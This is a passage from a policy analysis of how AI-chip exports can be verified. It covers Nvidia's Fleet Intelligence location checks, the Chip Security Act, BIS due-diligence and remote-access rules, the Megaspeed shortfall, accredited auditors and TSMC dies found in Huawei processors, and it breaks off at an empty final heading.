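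CSET nevertheless concludes that a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads, would be the most robust and feasible option, ahead of video inspections, inventory software and requests to mail chips in. The more chips there are to check, the cheaper pings are relative to physical inspections alone, because a server can ping another thousand chips at almost no extra cost.

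### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. In December 2025 it announced that it was developing an optional service for data-centre operators to monitor the health of their GPUs. Nvidia presented the service as a way to keep chips running, with dashboards for temperature, power use and performance. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report that the service could also indicate which country a chip was in. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia confirmed that it was working on a way to verify location using delays in communication with its own servers.

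The product is now generally available for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine that contains GPUs. The agent collects data on the machine and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It can read the machine's settings but not change them, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

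Fleet Intelligence also runs attestation, daily or on demand. The GPU signs measurements of its configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the tool can monitor an older H100 or H200 but can't prove its identity this way. The prototype suggests that the H100 itself isn't what prevents this. The omission matters because, under Epoch AI's assumptions, H100s and H200s made up most of the chips smuggled in 2024.

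The technical introduction is less informative about location. It describes "compute zones", groups of machines that an operator has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, and contains nothing about measuring reply times. The operator declares which zone a machine is in. If Fleet Intelligence doesn't also check this against reply times, a dishonest operator could enrol a machine in Shenzhen as one in Johor, and the dashboard would show it in Johor.

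On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to answer questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had previously been optional. In a statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The company will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

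The requirement covers neoclouds such as Megaspeed, the kind of customer that has caused the most trouble. Fleet Intelligence's reach still looks small next to the problem. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, while Epoch's median estimate is that about 466,000 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

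Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer that ignores it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Cutting off supplies, the obvious penalty, would not deter a front company. Nvidia would also be policing its own customers. To avoid such conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the landmark servers.

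### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would extend these checks to other chip makers and other kinds of buyer. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Huizenga's office.

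Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that by July it was one of three chip bills proposed as additions to the act. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that the three bills needed from congressional leaders. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cited people familiar with the talks who said that the bills had changed little.

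By 5 December, congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. The White House could still seek changes, and Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* describes a possible clash between Congress and President Trump over the chip measures. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that lawmakers were also arguing about unrelated parts of the bill, including military cooperation with Israel.

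The most recent public text is the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. It need not involve tracking. The text lists several options, among them:

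- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server.

The bill's "attestations" are ordinary company declarations, not cryptographic proofs. A US-headquartered company can use them only if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including repair and disposal. The department may vary the requirements by region and company. For example, it could accept a statement from Microsoft for a data centre in Germany and demand pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia.

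| Time after the law takes effect | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
|---|---|
| At once | Begin assessing the possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms |
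| Up to 2 years after such an assessment | May require stronger mechanisms |

If the president signed the defence bill in late December 2026, the basic requirement would have to be in place by late December 2027. It would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so it would not automatically cover chips already installed abroad.

The version that the committee passed in March required the final rule to make companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, or when there were signs of tampering, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The June text provides only that the rule "may" include this duty. This matters for ping-based verification, because a chip's failure to respond is of no use as a warning if nobody has to report it.

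The department would also gain the power to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and to demand that information from anyone who designs, sells or distributes the chips. This would provide a firm legal basis for a chip registry, although the department would not have to create one.

The bill doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, to chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, or to manufacturers such as TSMC that don't design the chips they make. The department can waive the requirements if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that other export-control powers haven't solved the problem of untracked foreign chips. To issue a waiver, it must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

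### Whether the mandate is feasible

The sponsors argue that under the present controls, companies have to vouch for chips they can no longer track. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported chips won't end up with the Chinese military. The sponsors also expect exporters to benefit. According to the original text that Bill Huizenga's office published in 2025, better detection is expected to allow more flexible controls and larger, quicker shipments to partner countries.

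The evidence supports the first part of this case better than the second. Forged leases, relabelled boxes and dummy servers would not help anyone answer a cryptographic challenge. CSET likewise expects location verification to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. But the Commerce Department only has to consider the promised flexibility in its report to Congress, and US policy became stricter in November, when BIS extended its licence requirement to five more countries.

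The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the SIA and other trade groups had written to the House committee, asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation and warning that the requirements might cost too much without achieving their aim.

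The claim that location verification is infeasible is now hard to defend. The H100 prototype worked, and Nvidia is making its own tool compulsory for some customers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster, a physicist by training, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions they could "of course" implement the measures. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster co-sponsored the bill, so his account is not neutral, but Nvidia's later announcement is consistent with it.

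The timetable looks manageable too. Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that a major chip redesign takes two or three years, but the June text doesn't oblige the department to require hardware changes. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the necessary key is already in its processors. An IAPS estimate cited in the same article suggests implementation could take as little as six months. The bill now allows a year, limits the department to techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, and begins with a review much like the one the trade groups requested.

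Nobody has tested delay-based location verification across a large commercial fleet whose owners had reason to cheat. To address this, CSET proposes a trial period in which each company chooses its own method, after which BIS could make the best one compulsory. The Chip Security Act would allow this approach.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposal doesn't match the way companies build, deploy and move chips. The objection has some force in the months before installation, when a chip may pass through several warehouses and owners without being switched on. It is much weaker once a chip reaches a data centre, where it usually stays in one rack, connected to a network, for years.

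### Back doors and hidden tracking

People debating the Chip Security Act have often treated location checks, back doors and kill switches as one issue, although they work differently. A back door is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. A kill switch lets someone disable the device remotely.

In late July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20 chip. Transformer links the Chinese concerns to the American tracking proposals. Within days, Nvidia said publicly that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that no secret back door is good, because hackers could use it too. The company has also said, "We don't install secret tracking devices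 in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

A location check doesn't need a kill switch. Nvidia is right that kill switches are dangerous, because anyone who stole a secret command that could shut down any H100 could attack hospitals, banks and laboratories around the world. In a location check, the chip just signs a number and returns it to a landmark server, which identifies the chip and estimates roughly how far away it is. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the bill, says the software would not reveal which models a customer is training or what data it is processing. The check doesn't have to be secret either, since customers knowingly install Fleet Intelligence and can read the agent's code.

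The bill partly addresses the concern. The June text doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area) or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. But it doesn't forbid the department from requiring them either, and another clause leaves the department's existing export-control powers untouched. The bill therefore gives foreign buyers no guarantee that Washington won't demand such features in the future.

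The Chinese regulator's best argument is also about trust. A customer can inspect the published agent but not all of the chip's firmware, and has to trust Nvidia that the firmware does nothing else. Regular location reports would also show the US government where foreign companies keep their computing power. The Center for AI Safety replies that operators already collect more revealing data, such as each GPU's power consumption and temperature. That is true, but a company may be willing to share temperatures with its supplier and still object to the supplier reporting to a foreign government.

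When the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia, it asked for explanations and documents but did not present proof of a back door. The Chinese government also wanted companies to buy domestic chips, which gave the regulator another reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia's. Even without the Chip Security Act, a government would have grounds to distrust American firmware, because Nvidia already writes and updates it.

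The danger for Nvidia is that buyers in other countries will share these doubts and turn to a rival such as Huawei. There is little sign of this so far. Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's, and prices in Shenzhen suggest that even Chinese buyers strongly prefer Nvidia hardware. The risk would grow if the gap narrowed, which is presumably why the bill requires a yearly assessment of foreign competitors and allows a waiver.

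### Critics who want a stronger bill

Some supporters of tracking think the bill requires too little and takes effect too slowly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's text with the original of May 2025. The committee's text extends the deadline for the first mechanisms and the reporting duty from 180 days to a year, and the deadline for the first assessment of stronger mechanisms from one year to two. The department "may" now require those stronger mechanisms, where the original used "shall". In the worst case, they would arrive about four years after the bill became law. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, suspects that industry pressure led to the changes.

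If smuggling continued at Epoch's estimated 2025 rate of 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, about 240,000 would reach China in the six months added by the first delay. That is a rough ceiling on the extra smuggling the delay would allow, since no mechanism would stop all smuggling, and a rushed system that produced thousands of false alarms might stop very little. The department could also act before the deadlines.

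Rehman's other main complaint is that the bill describes inspections only as "periodic". The wording allows unannounced visits but doesn't require them, so operators could have time to prepare. Under pressure from exporters, the Commerce Department could satisfy the law with scheduled inventories and company statements, without pinging any chips to check their location. Whether the Act changes much will therefore depend on the regulations, especially on whether they make reporting compulsory and require independent checks for high-risk buyers.

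Rehman also wants to require the department to keep the record of locations and end users. CSET similarly recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and for reporting any chip that is somewhere else. Otherwise, a reseller could pass on the reporting duty along with the chip, and the duty might end up with a company that no longer exists.

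## Checking who buys a chip and who uses it: due diligence rules

A location check can confirm that a server is in Johor, but not who owns it or which company is running jobs on it. US export rules leave those questions mainly to the companies that sell the hardware. Until recently, a seller with no grounds for suspicion could take the buyer's word. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying AI chips to a foreign data centre has also had to find out who the data centre's customers are.

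### What counts as knowledge

Many licence requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, user or destination. Knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability", so a reseller that thinks a buyer will probably send the servers to Shenzhen can't plead that it wasn't certain. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), BIS has begun to enforce this part of the definition, which has been in the regulations since 1996 and lets officials infer awareness from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts.

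The standard was central to a case against Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software. In July 2025, Cadence accepted a $95 million penalty from BIS and $45 million in forfeitures. It admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to developers of military supercomputers, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). NYU notes that the BIS settlement was based on what the company had reason to know, not just what it knew.

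BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how a seller should act under this standard. The seller first looks for red flags, such as a buyer who offers cash for very expensive goods, declines routine installation or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. A seller who finds a red flag must ask about the use, the user and the destination, and then judge whether the answers explain it. If they don't, the seller should drop the sale or put the facts to BIS in a licence application. A company that tells its sales staff not to discuss where goods are going is "self-blinding", which BIS usually treats as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

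The guidance imposes no general duty to check what a customer says unless there is a red flag. A careful smuggler therefore tries to look ordinary by setting up a plausible website, taking out a bank loan and asking for installation.

Penalties give lawful sellers a reason to be careful. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a maker of chip-factory equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over illegal exports to China worth about $126 million. BIS described the penalty, twice the value of the goods, as the legal maximum. A distributor that earns 5% on a suspicious $10 million sale of servers would gain $500,000 but risk a $20 million penalty, so the sale would lose money on average if the chance of that penalty exceeded 2.5%. A smuggler who can resell the same servers for $25 million or more has much more to gain.

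### How responsibility thins out along the chain

Each company's duty depends on the information it receives. If a reseller's new customer offers cash and asks for delivery to a freight forwarder, the reseller has to investigate. But the distributor that supplied the reseller has seen only a routine order from an established customer, and Nvidia has seen only a bulk order from a server maker. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, the companies further up the supply chain are not liable for a later diversion unless they knew of it. Nvidia may know much less about the final buyer than a small reseller does, even though it has far more compliance staff.

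One of BIS's red flags is meant to narrow this gap. If it is unclear who will ultimately own or use the goods, for example because the buyer is a distributor, the seller must resolve the uncertainty before going ahead. BIS applies this particularly to goods whose users a supplier would normally know, including advanced computing items. Applied strictly, the guidance would stop distributors from buying AI servers for stock, because the final users of those servers are not yet known.

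BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on 13 May 2025, added red flags specific to AI chips. One is a buyer who gives no final delivery or installation address. Another is a data centre that "does not or cannot affirm it has the infrastructure", in the words of Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. These signs are more useful to a manufacturer than a buyer paying in cash, because the manufacturer can ask for an address and a site description even when it sells through others.

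### The threshold for remote access

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is an interim final rule, so companies must comply with it even though BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, which includes China. BIS considers applications case by case.

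National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into an amount of hardware. The table's last column rounds the figures up to whole servers or racks.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million | Whole machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 72 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 eight-chip servers |
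| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 | 4 racks |

At a US price of $500,000 each, 28 B300 servers cost $14 million, a small order for a cloud company. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the TPP of those 28 servers.

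TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not how much work the chips do. Read literally, it exempts a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s all year (about 6.1 million chip-hours) but covers one that rents 800 for a day (19,200 chip-hours). A capacity threshold is easier to apply when someone orders hardware, because future use is unknown. But a customer can stay below it and still do a lot of computation by using fewer chips for longer.

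The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", sites whose networks let them share work and operate as a unit. An operator can't avoid the threshold by giving a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, because BIS would count all 900. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't make clear whether to combine the capacity used by separate restricted customers. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups rent 100 H100s each from one data centre, their total is about 15.8 million TPP, but each has only about 1.6 million. A single customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. No operator would see the others' contracts, so even an honest one might not know the customer's total.

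BIS also relies on its older control on chips "for" companies headquartered in China. BIS reads this control as applying when such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements. A Chinese customer using 60 of the 100 H100s at a small site is above 50% but far below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. One using 800 of the 100,000 H100s at a large site exceeds that threshold with less than 1% of the capacity.

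The new control doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't apply to computing power rented from an American site. A Chinese company could therefore rent 800 H100s in Texas without triggering the requirement that would apply in Malaysia. This makes some sense if the main worry is diversion, since American authorities can inspect a site in Texas much more easily than one in Malaysia, but less if the worry is what a Chinese company could do with the computing power.

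### Customers' customers and later changes of use

The control extends to a data centre's indirect customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a company from a restricted country, takes part in the training, or provides that company with models. Without such a provision, a Chinese developer could have a friendly company in Singapore rent the chips and hand over the finished model. But the last category is very wide and, read literally, could include a French AI company that rents large numbers of chips in Norway and sells a model to a Chinese manufacturer.

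The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. The computing power must serve no other purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. Compliance is hard to monitor because a customer could use the same chips to rank videos and, later, to train a chatbot. Katten points out that the preamble gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, even though the rule itself exempts them.

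If a data centre receives chips lawfully but later starts using them to provide computing power above the threshold to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. Whoever has the hardware is responsible for getting a licence, even if they took no part in importing it. Suppliers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty, according to National Law Review (2026). The notice makes it harder for the recipient to claim ignorance, though it doesn't prevent a change of use.

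Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that a pending application is not enough. The provision applies to a "significant volume" of computing power but doesn't define the term. A&O Shearman suggests in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that it may be reasonable to assume the 12 million TPP threshold applies.

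WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies a more basic problem, which is that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that keeps serving an existing customer on servers it already has hasn't exported anything or changed how the servers are used. The threat of losing future supplies may still be enough to make a growing cloud company apply for a licence.

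### The duty to ask, and the price of silence

Under the general guidance, a seller who sees no red flag may rely on the buyer's statements. For foreign data centres, the new rule instead requires suppliers to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers, and to be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the matter before the sale.

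Under the presumption, sellers no longer benefit from not asking. Suppose an operator in Penang tells a server maker that its customer list is confidential. Previously, the server maker might have accepted this as normal business practice. Now it needs other evidence, perhaps a description of the screening procedure and a signed statement that no group of restricted customers exceeds the threshold. If the server maker ships without such evidence, BIS doesn't have to prove what it suspected.

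The duty concerns the quality of the data centre's checks, but a supplier will mostly see documents that the data centre has written about itself. A dishonest operator can ignore the policy it hands over, and even an operator that follows its policy can miss a Chinese owner behind several layers of shell companies. Katten recommends contracts that prohibit use by restricted companies and resale to them, and that include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It also recommends keeping a running total of the computing power that each customer group uses. Those totals would be harder to fake than a policy, because an auditor could compare them with bills and usage logs.

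BIS's legal authority for this is open to question. In 2009 the agency advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access but that Congress never enacted. WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed that change in the law. In BIS's favour, the new control applies to the sale and use of hardware, and the definition of an in-country transfer already includes a change of end use. That argument is strongest for new shipments and weaker for an operator that only signs up another cloud customer.

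### Licences for five countries, and monthly reports

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. BIS decides case by case, considering the country's export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, so a buyer's chances depend partly on officials it cannot influence. The requirement helps BIS by letting it examine a buyer before the chips leave, when refusing them is still easy.

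The exemption for US-headquartered recipients depends on monthly reports, which the body of Katten's note, unlike its summary, requires from the exporter. Reports are due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. According to National Law Review, they must include:

- the parties and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the export classification, product name and stock code;
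- the TPP, the quantity and the date.

These items do not include serial numbers. A stock code identifies only the model, so BIS will learn that 800 B300 servers went to an American company's site in Johor, but not which 800. Suppliers could add a file of serial numbers with little extra work, since warehouse staff already scan them.

The exemption covers only the licence required for the country. An American cloud company in Johor can receive servers without a licence, but it faces the same limit on serving restricted customers as any other operator.

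### Conditions for selling the H200 to China

The licensing policy for H200 sales to China, which BIS revised in January 2026, requires the same kinds of check. The applicant must show that the sale won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers and that the Chinese buyer has adopted export compliance procedures, including customer screening. An independent laboratory in the United States must also have tested the product's performance and security. According to Baker McKenzie, applicants must also certify safeguards on remote access.

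BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also caps shipments of a product to China at half of what American customers have received of it, measured by total processing performance. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, for instance, Chinese buyers could have up to 300,000.

These conditions differ greatly in how easily BIS can check them. A second laboratory could repeat the performance test. BIS can check the cap using only reliable sales totals, which is true of few other chip rules. Customer screening is much harder to check, because the evidence is in China, where American officials can't inspect a company without the Chinese government's consent. A buyer could adopt good written procedures to get the licence and then rent the chips to a military laboratory. BIS might never find out, though if it did, it could refuse the buyer's next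 application.

### Megaspeed and the limits of a blacklist

Megaspeed is a hard case for these rules because the main evidence against it is a gap between two counts. Epoch AI's case list includes an apparent shortfall of 111,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 150 times the new threshold for remote access, but nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

A shortfall can be innocent, because the chips may be in storage, under repair, lawfully resold or at a site that the count missed. The natural check is to reconcile the chips received with those installed, in stock, under repair or lawfully resold, as mass-balance schemes do.

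A supplier could ask for these figures before each new delivery and compare a sample with the actual equipment. A large unexplained gap is a red flag once the supplier knows of it, and shipping more without an explanation risks a finding of knowledge. A supplier that never asks won't discover the gap, and the general guidance doesn't require it to ask until something else looks wrong. The November rule doesn't fully fix this, because it makes suppliers ask about a data centre's customers, while the question about Megaspeed is whether the chips are in the data centre at all.

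When the rule came out, the US government wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, according to The Vanguard USA. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement* notes that BIS may blacklist a foreign company for acting against US security interests even if it has broken no export rule. This lets the agency act on a suspicion it couldn't prove in court, but a company with an innocent explanation may lose its suppliers before anyone tests that explanation. Blacklisting also affects only future supplies and doesn't recover chips that have already gone.

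A blacklisted company may try to buy through a subsidiary. Before September 2025, a subsidiary was free to buy unless BIS had named it. That month, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more companies on the Entity List, its main blacklist, or on its list of military end users. If two listed companies owned 25% and 30% of a third, the third would be covered. The government suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

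The affiliates rule was due to come back into force when its suspension ended. BIS announced neither an extension nor a repeal in its news releases up to 16 November 2026. That is weak evidence that the rule has returned, because BIS doesn't announce every measure there. For example, the releases don't include its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies. A cautious exporter would check the current regulation before each sale and meanwhile treat majority-owned affiliates as restricted.

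Even when in force, the 50% test misses a second company that a listed company's owners set up in their own names, because the listed company owns no part of it. Two of BIS's red flags help here. One applies when a new customer shares senior managers with a listed company, and the other when a new customer orders something designed for a former customer that BIS has since listed. Both depend on the seller recognising the connection. A large supplier with years of records might spot it, but a reseller dealing with both companies for the first time probably wouldn't.

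### A buyer without enough data-centre space

A buyer's lack of data-centre capacity can be a warning sign, depending on when the seller checks and what the buyer can show. Suppose a new Thai cloud company orders 1,000 eight-chip B300 servers, worth about $500 million at US prices. Each server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so together they need about 14 megawatts, excluding cooling. The company has leased a building with a 2-megawatt supply, enough for about 140 of them.

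A seller could argue that it is normal for a customer not to have a finished site, because buyers order chips months before delivery, while their buildings are still under construction, and many rent space from another operator. If sellers refused all these customers, only established companies could buy. A new company would also find it hard to finance a building without an assured supply of chips.

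An order seven times too large for the buyer's only building should prompt questions even if the rest of its paperwork is perfect. Under BIS's May 2025 guidance, it is a red flag if a data centre does not affirm that it has the needed infrastructure. The guidance also pointed exporters towards scrutiny of sites above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. This order would need more than that. The mismatch resembles BIS's older example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

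The second argument is stronger, but it doesn't follow that the sale is unlawful. A red flag creates a duty to inquire, and the Thai company may have a good answer, such as a contract for a larger site with power from the month of delivery. The seller should confirm this with the landlord and the electricity company, because the buyer's documents may be false, as the leases were in the Super Micro case. The seller could also ship 140 servers first and send more as new racks come into service. A genuine operator would lose little, because it can't use the other 860 servers yet, while a smuggler would have to install each batch before getting the next.

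The November rule requires the seller to get a licence unless the Thai company has a US parent. This moves the first judgement from the seller to BIS, which can ask about the site before anything ships. Asking about the site remains important when the buyer is in a country with no licence requirement, because the seller may be the only one who asks.

### Accredited private auditors

Neither BIS nor the sellers can easily examine thousands of data centres and their customer lists. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for private auditors accredited by BIS would help both. An auditor could visit an operator and share the findings with all its suppliers, so Dell, HPE and Super Micro wouldn't each have to repeat the work.

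An auditor could also protect business secrets, because the operator would open its customer records to the auditor, who would tell suppliers only whether the checks were adequate. For this to work, BIS would have to accept the auditor's certificate as the "sufficient information" that suppliers need. BIS could treat the certificate as strong evidence but not a complete defence, so that a supplier who learned of a problem from another source would still have to act.

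BIS already relies on private examiners in narrower roles. Its H200 policy requires independent testing, and Applied Materials agreed in its settlement to conduct several audits of its own export compliance and to certify the results each year. Customer checks leave more room for error than chip tests, because an auditor has to judge whether a company's declared owners are its real ones.

The main weakness is that the audited company would normally choose and pay the auditor. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $200,000 a year from an operator for five years. An honest failing report could cost the auditor that $1 million. If its accreditation is worth $10 million in future business, a false pass is profitable unless the chance of losing the accreditation exceeds 10%. For a client worth $5 million, that threshold rises to 50%. The largest operators, where a false pass would do the most harm,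 would therefore have the most influence over their auditors.

This incentive would be weaker if BIS assigned the auditors and repeated some of their checks, and weaker still if it also fixed the fee, prevented clients from dismissing auditors and limited the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. Making chip sellers choose and pay the auditors would not solve the problem, because sellers also want the sale to go ahead.

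If auditors were paid from a common fund, their pay would not depend on the result of the audit. A charge of 0.1% would add $500 to the price of a $500,000 server. If companies exported a million chips a year in eight-chip servers, the charge would raise $62.5 million a year, enough for 1,250 audits at $50,000 each. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the charge would have to be a genuine fee that matched the cost of the service. Servers shipped from Taiwan would need a separate arrangement.

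Even if auditors were paid independently, they could check only what they are allowed to see. An operator's records may show that a Singaporean company rents 800 chips, but that company's contract to train a model for someone in Shanghai is in the company's own files. To trace the work that far, the operator would need the right to audit its customers, and those customers would need the right to audit theirs.

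## Checking for whom a chip was made: provenance at the factory

A server maker has to find out where finished chips are going, while a foundry has to find out who really ordered a design before making it. Huawei designs its own AI processors, so it doesn't need to smuggle Nvidia's if a leading foundry will make its dies. US rules have barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, but TSMC made nearly three million dies on another company's orders that probably ended up at Huawei.

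### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

In the autumn of 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and that TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. TSMC confirms in its annual report that it warned the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have been diverted to a restricted company.

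According to Claims Journal (2025), the die matched a design that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. Sophgo had denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the department.

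Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, made the estimate of nearly three million dies. In a letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) called Sophgo a front company for Huawei and, citing the newsletter SemiAnalysis, valued the wafers at roughly $500 million. Together the two estimates imply about $170 a die. Three million dies is several times Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but the two counts are not directly comparable because an Ascend 910B is much slower than an H100.

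TSMC argues in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses the final products (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips*, 2025). That may explain why it didn't know about Huawei, but it is a weaker answer to Heim's criticism that the design was plainly for AI and TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China.

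Two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more. The legal maximum is twice the value of the goods, which would be $1 billion on $500 million of wafers. That would far exceed BIS's usual fines. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for sending Huawei hard drives worth over $1.1 billion, and Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was the agency's second-highest stand-alone penalty, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. In August 2026, almost two years after the teardown, the House committee's chairman still called TSMC's penalty "potential".

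### The presumption and the ways around it

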